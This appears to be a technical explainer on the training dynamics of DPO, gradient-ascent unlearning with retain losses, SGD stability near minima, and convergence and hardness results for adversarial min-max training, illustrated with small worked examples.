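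A token's score is the inner product of its weight vector W and the hidden embedding h, the activations entering the final layer. DPO pushes h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), which raises the score of any token whose vector points that way, whatever the token means. As a one-dimensional illustration, suppose W is 1 for "No" (preferred), 2 for "Never" (rejected) and −1 for "Yes". DPO then pushes h in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. Moving h by −0.5 lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, so "No" rises relative to "Never" as intended, but the score of "Yes" also rises by 0.5.

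For longer answers they derived a measure of similarity, the CHES score:

⟨Σh⁺, Σh⁻⟩ − ‖Σh⁺‖²

Here Σh⁺ and Σh⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected answers, and the angle brackets are the inner product. When the group trained models on subsets of data with different scores, higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of the preferred answer. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these falls.

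Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both answers were usually refusals, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. The theory treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and describes only the direction of change at a given moment, but this experiment supports it in a full model.

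The two accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the damage. Squeezing explains why probability concentrates on the top choice and why unrelated responses lose it. Shifts in hidden embeddings explain why the preferred answer can become less likely even though training pushes it up, and why an answer with the opposite meaning can replace it. Mouiche and Bahi's result on Pythia-410M fits this division. Ren and Sutherland's remedy of first training on the rejected answers reduced the fall in unrelated responses from 27.55 to 20.27, but the preferred answer still fell by 12.20, compared with 11.90 without the remedy.

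The cancellation does little to protect unlearning. Pure ascent has no preferred answer, and gradient difference applies its descent steps to the retain set, which has different contexts. Only methods that also train a replacement answer to the same question, such as "I don't know", come close to meeting the conditions of the proof. Ascent also moves the hidden embedding away from the target's vector, which lowers the scores of tokens with similar vectors, including other reasonable answers.

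### How the damage reaches unrelated inputs

The output layer alone is enough to carry the damage elsewhere. An ascent step in a forget context with hidden embedding h changes the layer's weights, and the scores in any other context, with embedding h′, change by

(⟨h, h′⟩ / ‖h‖²) × the change in the forget context

Only contexts whose embeddings are at right angles to h are unaffected. Such contexts are rare. In one set of opinion questions, Razin and colleagues found that every inner product between prompt embeddings was positive for each of three models.

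Suppose the ratio is one half, and D, the token that training suppresses in the table, is the correct answer to an unrelated question. Before training, the model answers that question with D at a probability of 0.90, and A, B and C at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. D falls to 0.82 after one ascent step in the forget context and to 0.15 after five, by which point A has risen to 0.72. The model now answers the unrelated question with A, the token that squeezing favoured in the forget context. If the same few tokens gain in many forget contexts, they can dominate everywhere, which may be one cause of the repetitive gibberish seen on TOFU.

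The earlier layers also spread the damage. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training example on another as a product of three factors: the error on the training example, the similarity between the gradients of the two inputs' scores, and a term for the softmax. In a small image classifier, training on a handwritten 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9. Reversing the direction of training would, through the same similarity, lower the probability of "4" for real 4s outside the forget set.

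This overlap helps to explain how TOFU models can collapse even though each parameter has moved by less than 0.00006. In Llama-2-7B, a score is the sum of 4,096 products, one for each entry of the hidden embedding. If those entries have a typical size of 1, shifting each weight by 0.00006 in the harmful direction changes the score by about 0.25, and changes in the 32 layers below add to this. AdamW's normalisation makes such coordinated shifts easier, and it also means the exact proportion ηpₖ holds only for plain gradient steps.

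## When a retain loss stops the runaway

Because the model uses shared parameters for the forget and retain sets, ascent on the forget loss F can damage retain performance, but a retain loss R can also limit the ascent. As the parameters move, R rises and its gradient opposes further movement. The objective R − ρF has a minimum only if this opposing gradient eventually outgrows the gradient of ρF. For quadratic losses, this condition sets a definite upper limit on ρ. For cross-entropy loss, a sufficiently flexible model may have no safe value of ρ.

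### A limit set by curvature

Take a model with one parameter θ, and let R = ½θ² and F = ¼(θ − 1)². The retain loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the forget loss at θ = 1. The gradient of R − ρF is θ − 0.5ρ(θ − 1), which is zero at

θ = −0.5ρ / (1 − 0.5ρ)

| ρ | Stationary point | R there | F there | Steps to halve the distance to it (η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 9 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 14 |
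| 1.5 | −3 | 4.5 | 4 | 27 |
| 1.9 | −19 | 180.5 | 100 | 138 |
| 2 | none | – | – | – |

At ρ = 2 the squared terms cancel and the loss becomes θ − ½, which decreases without bound as θ decreases. Above ρ = 2 the only stationary point is a maximum. At ρ = 3 this maximum is at θ = 3, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance from it by 1.05 at every step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. A run that starts at θ = 0 is near θ = −392 after those 100 steps.

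The threshold for ρ is the ratio of R's curvature to F's. R has a curvature of 1 and F has a curvature of 0.5, so R − ρF has a curvature of 1 − 0.5ρ, which is positive only for ρ below 2. A run with ρ just under 2 converges, but raising ρ from 1 to 1.9 multiplies the retain loss at the minimum by 361. Convergence also slows, so over a few dozen steps a run at ρ = 1.9 looks much like a divergent one.

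With many parameters, the curvature must be positive in every direction v:

vᵀH_R v − ρ vᵀH_F v > 0

where H_R and H_F are the Hessians of the two losses. The direction with the least retain curvature relative to forget curvature therefore sets the limit. Suppose a model has two parameters, with retain curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and a forget curvature of 0.1 for both. The limit on ρ is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other, so ρ must stay below 0.1. In a linear model with squared error and more parameters than retain examples, R does not curve at all in some directions. If F curves in any of them, no positive ρ gives a minimum.

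The curvature of a neural network's objective varies with the parameters, so positive curvature at a stationary point guarantees only a local minimum. The objective may still fall without limit farther from that point.

### Why the cross-entropy loss is harder to hold

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) with m = y x·θ, where x is the input and y is +1 or −1. Its curvature approaches zero for large positive or negative m. Far from the starting parameters, whether R outweighs ρF therefore depends on their slopes.

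As θ moves far along a direction v, the slope of an example's loss approaches max(0, −y x·v). This is zero if moving along v favours the correct answer and positive if it favours the wrong one. Let r(v) be the average of these slopes over the retain set and f(v) the average over the forget set. The slope of R − ρF then approaches r(v) − ρf(v), and the objective is unbounded below if this is negative for any v.

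Conversely, if r(v) is at least ρf(v) in every direction v, R − ρF cannot fall below −ρ ln 2, because each example's loss lies between max(0, −m) and max(0, −m) + ln 2. The largest ρ that keeps R − ρF bounded below is therefore the smallest value of r(v)/f(v) over all directions. This result follows from the definitions of the losses, not from an experiment.

Disagreement within the retain set can provide the needed slope. Suppose a one-parameter model is trained on a retain set that contains the same question four times, three times with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and a forget set that contains it once with "yes". Moving towards "no" raises R with slope 0.75 and F with slope 1, so the limit on ρ is 0.75. For ρ below this limit, the probability of "yes" at the minimum is (0.75 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 0.75 at ρ = 0, 0.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.17 at ρ = 0.7.

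That protection disappears if the model can tell the two sets apart. Suppose the retain set contains the input (1, 0) and the forget set the input (1, 1), both with label +1. Adding (1, −2) to the weights raises the retain example's score by 1 and lowers the forget example's score by 1. Repeating this step drives R towards zero while F grows without limit, so the combined loss has no lower bound even at ρ = 0.001. In general, if a model can classify the whole retain set correctly while misclassifying at least one forget example, no positive ρ prevents the runaway, though a smaller ρ slows it.

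The argument extends to language models through the final layer. Suppose the correct token has the highest score at every position in the retain set, but not at at least one position in the forget set. Multiplying the final layer's weights by a growing number t then sends R to zero, while F grows in proportion to t.

Whether a real model can reach such a state depends on the retain set. TOFU's is small, and the original Llama-2-7B had nearly memorised its answers, scoring 0.98 on ROUGE in tests by Huang and colleagues. A pretraining corpus is far too large for a model to fit perfectly, and the same short context often continues in different ways, so a retain loss on such a corpus should resist change in many more directions.

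Replacing R with a KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set does not restore a lower bound on the objective, because that divergence stays at zero if only the forget predictions change. Setting a limit on the retain loss instead of giving it a fixed weight fails for the same reason.

A similar difficulty arises in positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on positive examples and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. The usual method estimates the error on negatives by treating the whole mixture as negative and subtracting the part due to its positives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* that this subtraction leaves the estimate with no lower bound if the model is flexible enough and the loss has no upper bound.

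A small neural network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 positive and 59,900 unlabelled examples, reached a training loss below zero while its test loss rose, even with a bounded loss function. The proposed remedy replaces the estimated error on negative examples with zero whenever it falls below zero, because a true error cannot be negative. R − ρF does not estimate any such quantity, so it has no equally natural stopping level.

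### What a weight penalty costs

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective, which under plain gradient descent is the same as weight decay. In a linear model with logistic loss, F grows at most in proportion to ‖θ‖, while the penalty grows with its square. Any positive λ therefore restores a floor, however large ρ is. If the inputs have average length X, the objective cannot fall below

−ρ ln 2 − ρ²X²/(2λ)

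With ρ = 1, X = 1 and λ = 0.01, this bound is −50.7.

The penalty also weakens what the model should keep. Suppose one parameter controls the answer to a retain question and another controls the answer to a forget question, with ρ = 1. Minimising the penalised objective gives:

| λ | Probability of the correct retain answer | Probability of the correct forget answer | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
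| 0.01 | 0.97 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.08 |

A penalty on the parameters' distance from zero that is strong enough to keep the forget loss moderate leaves the retain answer barely better than chance. Penalising distance from the original parameters instead would give the same kind of floor without erasing what the model already knows.

Depth weakens the guarantee, because in the chain of k single-number layers the forget loss grows like u^k while the penalty grows only like u². With two layers, the penalty provides a floor only if λ is at least about as large as ρ, and with three or more it never provides one. The explicit weight penalty that Garg and colleagues suggest trying may help during a run, but a squared penalty cannot guarantee a floor in every deep model.

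The choice of loss matters as much as the depth. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse R − F plus a ridge penalty, using the exponential loss e^(−m) as a tractable substitute for the logistic loss. This is reasonable for descent, because the two losses nearly agree once m is large and positive. Under ascent m becomes negative, where the logistic loss grows linearly but the exponential loss grows faster than any quadratic penalty.

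In their simplest setting, where every example that involves a parameter w pushes it the same way, the stationary points satisfy

w e^w = (A − B)/λ

Here A is the fraction of retain examples that involve w, and B is the same fraction for forget examples. If B is larger than A, the objective has no lower bound. If B − A also exceeds λ/e, or about 0.37λ, the equation has no solution and the objective has no stationary point. With λ = 0.01, a difference of 0.4 percentage points is enough. This makes ascent look less stable than it would be under a logistic loss with the same penalty.

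### What a retain loss did in practice

Adding a retain loss usually reduces the damage from ascent. Garg and colleagues report that in the TOFU comparison, plain ascent reduced Phi-1.5's utility to zero, while gradient difference left it at 0.36, or 0.28 with LoRA. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, perplexity on general text was 15.8 with plain ascent and 10.8 with gradient difference, but 31.8 when gradient difference was combined with LoRA. A low retain loss does not prove that the objective has a minimum. In the LoRA runs on Phi-1.5, the gradients were exploding despite the retain term.

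*Crossing the Margin Cliff* examines where such runs end. It takes the position in each forget answer where the model is most uncertain and subtracts the log-probability of the most likely other token from that of the correct token. The result is negative for a retrained model, because such a model usually gives another token a higher probability.

| Llama-3 model size | Lead after gradient difference | Lead of the retrained model |
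|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −2.33 | −4.01 |
| 3 billion | −1.55 | −4.17 |
| 8 billion | −5.42 | −4.93 |

The two smaller models ended with a higher lead than the retrained model, while the largest overshot the retrained model and lost its general utility. This was the only overshoot among the 42 combinations of 14 methods and three model sizes.

The paper attributes the pattern to shared language. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in TOFU's forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so suppressing them raises the retain loss. The floor in the paper's theory disappears when there is no overlap, which agrees with the slope argument. But for gradient difference, the theorem assumes a floor rather than deriving one. The paper also argues that longer training would not move the end point, but this holds only if the run has reached a minimum and not just the end of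 its schedule.

### Random batches and the old minimum

The conditions so far apply to training on the full gradient. In practice, each step uses a random batch whose curvature differs from the average, and these differences can make training unstable even if the average step is stable.

Suppose each step multiplies the distance from a minimum by either 1.5 or 0.4, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.95, so the expected distance shrinks. But the average squared factor is 1.205, so the expected squared distance grows by about 20% per step. This growth comes from rare runs that draw 1.5 unusually often. A typical run draws the two factors about equally often, so its distance is multiplied by about 0.6 every two steps.

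Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, worked out when such noise makes ordinary training leave a minimum. Their condition uses the coherence σ, which measures how far the curvatures of individual examples point in the same directions. They build a matrix with entries

Sᵢⱼ = ‖Hᵢ^½ Hⱼ^½‖

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i's loss and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coherence is the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the largest eigenvalue of any single Hᵢ. If each example curves the loss in only one direction, σ is 1 when those directions are all at right angles. It is n when n examples have identical curvature (the paper gives √n for this case, but an n × n matrix of ones has a largest eigenvalue of n).

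With batch size B, the expected distance from the minimum diverges if the largest curvature of the average loss exceeds either 2/η or

(σ/η) / √(n/B − 1)

For η = 0.1, n = 1,000 and B = 10, the full-gradient limit is 20. With σ = 1, the noise limit is only about 1, because a batch that contains one of the orthogonal examples moves the model 100 times as far in that example's direction as the full gradient would.

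In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), Chang and Khanna extend this analysis to unlearning. They assume that the gradient of every example's loss is zero at the original minimum, as it would be in a model that fits all its training data. The original minimum then remains a stationary point of R − ρF for every ρ, and forgetting depends on whether small displacements from it grow. If w is the displacement, each step gives

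w ← Jw, where J = I − η(1 − α)H_R + ηαH_F

I is the identity matrix, and H_R and H_F are now averages over random retain and forget batches. The weight α corresponds to ρ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.3 means ρ ≈ 0.43. As in the quadratic example, the average displacement over batches grows in any direction where H_R − ρH_F is negative. Descent on the retain loss can cancel ascent on the forget loss if the two sets curve the loss in the same directions; otherwise nothing opposes the ascent.

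To include the noise, Chang and Khanna pair every retain example with every forget example and take a weighted average of each pair's Hessians. They define σ as the coherence of these pairs and D as the average over all of them. With n_r retain and n_f forget examples, their divergence theorem states that the expected squared distance goes to infinity if the largest eigenvalue of D is at least

√2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

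Higher coherence raises the threshold, so a model with more closely aligned examples is harder to move. The proof uses only the accumulated batch noise, which depends on the square of each set's weight. Squaring removes the sign of the forget term, so the same criterion would apply if the model descended on both sets. The theorem therefore describes when noise destabilises the old minimum. The effect of ascent itself appears only in the average of J.

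The accompanying convergence theorem is much weaker. It states that if the largest eigenvalue of D is below a certain value, the model returns to the old minimum for at least one choice of Hessians. The proof chooses a forget set with no curvature, which exerts no push on the model. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the model will return when a particular forget set does exert a push.

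They tested both thresholds on artificial quadratic losses with 50 retain and 50 forget examples, α = 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 2 for D. In this set-up the average step always moves towards the minimum, so any escape comes from noise. With η = 1, the divergence theorem predicts escape for any σ up to 212 (out of a possible 2,500) when B = 5, but only up to 71 when B = 25. They ran 1,000 updates ten times for each setting and called a setting divergent if the distance grew at least 1,000-fold in most runs. The observed boundary followed the predicted ones closely, especially for batches of ten or more. At B = 5 and σ = 212, the theorems guarantee convergence only if the largest eigenvalue is below about 0.7 and divergence only if it is at least 2, so neither covers the values in between.

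### Memorised examples and easier escape

This account predicts that a model will forget memorised examples more easily than examples it has learned through a shared pattern. If the model has fitted the random peculiarities of each example, the examples' curvatures should be nearly at right angles and σ should be low, whereas σ should be high if it has learned a pattern that they all share.

Chang and Khanna analysed a two-layer network trained on inputs in which one half contains a signal shared by the whole dataset and the other half contains random noise. Their upper bound on the coherence is larger when the signal is very strong than when it is very weak, but by their formula it is at most twice as large. They also obtain these figures by dividing one upper bound by another, which does not strictly bound the ratio. The theorem therefore gives only modest support to the prediction.

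Experiments support it more directly. The researchers trained small networks on 50 of these artificial examples, then ran 90 unlearning steps with 25 of those examples as the forget set. The networks that memorised the most, with low training loss but high test error, had the highest forget loss after unlearning.

A repeat of the test used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Noise of variance 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 was added to the images to encourage memorisation. Each model was trained to 100% accuracy and then made to unlearn 10% of the training set with α = 0.3. After 450 steps, the average forget losses were 2.50, 2.93 and 5.58. The two lower noise levels are hard to separate, since their standard deviations were 2.35 and 1.29, but the noisiest models clearly forgot faster. No retain loss is reported, so the results do not establish whether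 the noisier models forgot selectively or were just easier to damage.

Dexter and colleagues note that linear stability has no meaning for pure cross-entropy on perfectly fitted data, because the minimum lies at infinity. Their analysis does apply if training uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1. In the one-example model, a target of 0.9 puts the minimum at w = ln 9, or about 2.2. Chang and Khanna's analysis of a two-layer network assumes a finite minimum, which may not exist because the network uses the plain logistic loss.

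### Whether escape counts as success

Chang and Khanna count escape from the old minimum as successful unlearning. They defend this by noting that many earlier papers also judge forgetting by the forget loss or by how far the parameters moved. By that standard, the noisiest CIFAR-10 models did best. But random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. A loss of 5.58 means the model typically gave the correct class a probability of about 0.4%, far below chance.

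Other researchers treat divergence as the failure itself. Huang and colleagues define collapse as giving nearly the same prediction in every context, and try to prevent it by not using ascent. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues judge a model by how closely its predictions match those of retrained models. When they unlearned parts of CIFAR-10 with ascent, alone or alternating with descent on the retain set, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Zhang and colleagues blame catastrophic collapse on the speed of divergence, but consider some divergence "necessary and perhaps unavoidable", because unlearning has to undo earlier training.

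The disagreement is partly about where a run should end. Under Chang and Khanna's assumptions, the model must leave the old minimum to forget anything, but it must also settle somewhere else for the result to be useful. Suppose the retain loss is R = ½θ² and ρ = 1, and the forget loss is either F = θ² or F = 1 − e^(−θ²). Both forget losses have the same curvature at θ = 0, so linear stability analysis predicts the same escape for both. With F = θ², θ then grows in magnitude without limit. With F = 1 − e^(−θ²), which cannot exceed 1, the model settles at θ = 0.83 or −0.83, where the forget loss is 0.5.

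## Adversarial training with two opposed players

The training described so far updates a single set of parameters. Small gradient steps on R − ρF can diverge or converge, but they cannot cycle. Adversarial training adds an opponent with its own parameters and the opposite objective, and the two players may cycle indefinitely without either reaching a solution.

### Why two players can circle

By the descent lemma, every small enough gradient step on R − ρF lowers it unless the gradient is zero. With such steps, the model can never return to a point it has left, because the objective was higher there. With large steps it can. For example, on the loss ½θ², a step size of 2 makes the parameter alternate between θ and −θ forever.

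With two players, x takes steps that lower a function f(x, y), and y takes steps that raise it:

x ← x − η ∂f/∂x

y ← y + η ∂f/∂y

This procedure is called gradient descent-ascent. The second player is usually a network, but it can also be a Lagrange multiplier (a weight that grows while the model violates a limit) or a simulated attacker that fine-tunes the model.

If f has the form g(x) − h(y), neither player's gradient depends on the other's variable, and together they perform ordinary descent on g(x) + h(y). If the players interact, there may be no single function that both descend. The standard example is f = xy. Its solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

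At any other point the players move in the direction (−y, x). If this were the descent direction of a smooth function f, then ∂f/∂x would be y and ∂f/∂y would be −x. The mixed second derivatives of f would then be 1 and −1, but they must be equal for a smooth function, so no such f exists. The direction is also perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, so under gradient flow the players circle the solution at a constant distance.

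### Five ways to take a step

A computer trains in finite steps, and the result depends on the update rule. On f = xy, each update multiplies the pair (x, y) by a fixed matrix, and the magnitude of the matrix's largest eigenvalue gives the long-run factor by which the distance from the origin changes per step.

If both players move simultaneously, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The eigenvalues of this update are 1 ± iη, with magnitude √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1 this is about 1.005, and 1,000 steps multiply the distance from the origin by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Each step follows the tangent to the circle around the origin and so ends slightly outside it.

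Smaller steps help here, although they didn't help with pure gradient ascent. The players still circle the equilibrium, but with η = 0.01 their distance from it grows by a factor of only 1.65 over 10,000 steps, which is the same total training time (η × number of steps) as before.

If the players alternate, y responds to the new value of x and becomes y + η(x − ηy). The matrix now has determinant 1 and trace 2 − η², so its eigenvalues are

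1 − η²/2 ± √((1 − η²/2)² − 1)

For η below 2, these are complex numbers of size exactly 1. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players move along an ellipse. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, they stay between 0.98 and 1.03 from the solution and complete a lap about every 63 steps. Saving the model 16 steps later would give a point a quarter of a lap away, although the training curves would look equally healthy.

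The extragradient method first takes a trial step to (x − ηy, y + ηx), then returns to the starting point and moves using the gradient measured at the trial point:

x ← x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y ← y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The eigenvalues are 1 − η² ± iη, with size √(1 − η² + η⁴). For η = 0.1 this is √0.9901, so 1,000 steps shrink the distance to about 0.007 of its original value. Simultaneous steps on xy + (η/2)(x² − y²) would produce the same update, so looking ahead on this problem is equivalent to adding a little curvature to each player's objective, which damps the rotation.

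Optimistic gradient descent-ascent obtains nearly the same effect without a second gradient evaluation. It uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which extrapolates the next gradient from the last two. If the position is written as a complex number z = x + iy, the update is z ← z + 2iηz − iηz(previous). Its per-step factors solve λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0, and the larger one has magnitude 0.9949 when η = 0.1.

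Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found that plain descent-ascent can converge on this problem, which was long assumed impossible, if the players sometimes use negative step sizes. In the first step of each pair, x uses step size h and y uses −h. In the second, they swap signs. The cross terms cancel over the two steps, leaving (1 − h²)x and (1 − h²)y. With h = 1, the players reach the solution in two steps.

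| Method, with step size 0.1 | Average factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.0050 | 145 | 1,000 |
| Alternating | 1 | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1,000 |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | 0.007 | 2,000 |
| Optimistic | 0.9949 | 0.006 | 1,000 |
| Alternately negative | 0.9950 | 0.007 | 1,000 |

Giving the players different constant step sizes doesn't stop the spiral. If x uses α and y uses β, the determinant of the simultaneous update is 1 + αβ, which exceeds 1 whenever both are positive. Step sizes of 0.01 and 1 give the same long-run growth as 0.1 for both players, because the products are equal.

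### What theory can guarantee

The function xy belongs to the easiest class, convex-concave problems, in which f never curves downwards in x or upwards in y. One way to solve such problems is to average the points that the players visit. With η = 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, 1,000 simultaneous steps on xy end 1.65 times as far from the solution at the origin as they started, while the average of all the points is about 0.02 times the starting distance away. Averaging has limited value for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a poor one. Shugart and Altschuler call average iterates "nonsensical models" in this setting.

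Extragradient and optimistic steps make the last point itself converge. *Extragradient Method* (2021) proves that the squared gradient at the last extragradient point shrinks at least as fast as 1/K after K steps. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) extends such guarantees to problems with constraints, where a standard gap function, which measures how much the players can still improve, shrinks as 1/√T after T steps. It credits the two methods to Korpelevich (1976) and Popov (1980).

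Guarantees are weaker if f is concave in y but not convex in x. This happens when a network x minimises the largest of several losses and y weights those losses, shifting towards whichever is currently worst. A method can then look for a point where a smoothed version of the worst-case loss Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) is nearly flat. As in ordinary training, the loss at such a point can still be high.

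The number of gradient evaluations needed for this weaker guarantee is now fairly well understood. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that reducing the remaining slope to ε takes at least on the order of ε⁻³ evaluations, or ε⁻⁶ with noisy gradients. Their bounds cover methods that only move along coordinates revealed by earlier gradients, and known algorithms match them up to a logarithmic factor. Ordinary nonconvex minimisation needs ε⁻², or ε⁻⁴ with noisy gradients. With noisy gradients, making the slope ten times smaller therefore takes about a million times as many evaluations, compared with ten thousand times as many in ordinary minimisation.

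When both players are neural networks, f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y. The players can then cycle, and they can also converge to the wrong place. Consider

f = ½x² + xy + ¼y², with x and y between −1 and 1

Simultaneous steps of 0.1 that start near x = y = 0 converge to that point, because the update's eigenvalues have size √0.955, about 0.977, which is below 1. But the opponent, y, is meant to maximise f, and with x = 0 it could raise f from 0 to 0.25 by moving to either 1 or −1. It has settled on its worst possible reply. In a suppression run, the model would look well defended only because the opponent had stopped attacking properly.

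### How hard the general case is

Several results from 2020 to 2026 establish that no method can avoid such trouble efficiently on every problem. They apply even to the goal of finding a stationary point, where neither player has a useful slope to follow. This goal is undemanding, since even the bad limit in the last example is a stationary point.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis began this line of work with *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020). They proved that checking whether a full min-max solution exists is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions always exist at a small enough scale, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding the far end of a path through an exponentially large graph. A program can compute each next point on the path, but no known general method reaches the end in polynomial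 time.

Their proof let each player's permitted moves depend on the other's. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem is PPAD-hard even when f is bilinear, if the players face different coupled constraints. In most adversarial training each player chooses its parameters freely, so for several years the hardness result did not cover the usual case.

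Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed this gap in February by proving that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even if each variable simply ranges between 0 and 1. In ordinary training, finding a fixed point of gradient descent belongs to CLS, a class believed to be smaller than PPAD, in which a potential function improves along the path. They attribute the difference to the lack of such a function in min-max problems, which also lets the players circle on xy.

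*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) gives a proof that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It shows that an algorithm that can learn about f only by querying its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables or in 1/ε, even with unlimited computation between queries. A developer isn't quite this restricted, because the code of both networks is available, but gradient-based training uses little beyond values and gradients.

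The difficulty arises even with simple objectives. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard for quadratics in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result at the same time and showed that the quadratic problem is PPAD-complete.

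In the latest result, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues proved that deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries even when each player controls only one number. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this minimum by about 3.2. They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm can inspect the code for f, so no algorithm can find highly accurate solutions in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every CLS problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This does not imply that moderate accuracy takes much computation in two dimensions.

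In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). All these min-max results still stand because none of them depends on that hypothesis. The NP-hardness result matters only if P differs from NP, which remained an open question in November according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The PPAD and CLS results assume that those classes can't be solved in polynomial time, while the query bounds need no such assumption.

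Hardness results describe the worst problems in a class. They rule out a training method that works on every problem in the class, but a particular pair of networks may still be easy to train.

### Reversing the gradient of a domain classifier

Domain-adversarial training is an early example of training one network to make another fail. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to help a model work on a new kind of data that has no labels. They call this new data the target domain, meaning the domain on which the model should perform well. The method makes the internal features of the old and new data indistinguishable, in the hope that a predictor trained on the old data will work on both.

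The network has three parts: a feature extractor with parameters θ_f, a label predictor with parameters θ_y, and a domain classifier with parameters θ_d that guesses which kind of data each input came from. If L_y is the label loss and L_d the domain classifier's loss, the updates are

θ_y ← θ_y − η ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − η ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − η(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

A gradient-reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this easy to program. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −λ, so one ordinary backward pass computes all three updates. This is the adversarial objective R − ρ · min F, with λ as ρ.

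An untrained classifier gives the extractor almost random directions, so developers usually introduce the reversal gradually. The standard schedule is

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the completed fraction of training. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the run, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. Most of training therefore takes place at nearly full strength, and the schedule does nothing to damp a rotation that appears then.

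*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) claims that stochastic gradient descent with a gradient reversal layer converges to a saddle point, where neither player can improve alone. A two-parameter example gives reason to doubt this. Suppose the features of one domain all sit at 0 and those of the other at θ, and the classifier's score is ψ times the feature. Near θ = ψ = 0, the game behaves like f = ½θψ. With reversal weight λ and learning rate η, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + λη²/4), so with λ = 1 and η = 0.1 the distance grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller λ slows this outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. With λ = 0.1, the distance still grows by 13% over the same number of steps.

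The label loss can supply the missing damping. If it is also lowest at θ = 0 and has curvature a there, the players converge whenever a exceeds ηλ/4, which is 0.025 for η = 0.1 and λ = 1. But the label loss may be nearly flat in the directions that separate the domains, because those directions are often unrelated to the labels.

Gradient reversal can also fail when one player becomes too strong. If the classifier gives the correct domain a probability of 0.999, the derivative of its loss with respect to its score is only 0.001, and the extractor receives almost no signal. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) lists this vanishing gradient as a weakness of the method. An unusual input that the classifier gets badly wrong can instead produce a very large reversed gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, reports that earlier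 researchers clipped the classifier's gradient to prevent the resulting instability.

Reversal also has no natural stopping point when the classifier responds slowly. Guessing between two equally common domains gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, but the extractor can push the loss higher by swapping the domains' positions. A classifier that gave the right domain a probability of 0.9 then gives it 0.1, and its loss rises to 2.30. The features still contain the domain information, and the classifier can recover it by changing the sign of its weights. Poor accuracy from the classifier used in training is therefore weak evidence that the features hide this information. Training a new classifier from scratch on the finished features is a better test.

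### Damping the opponent

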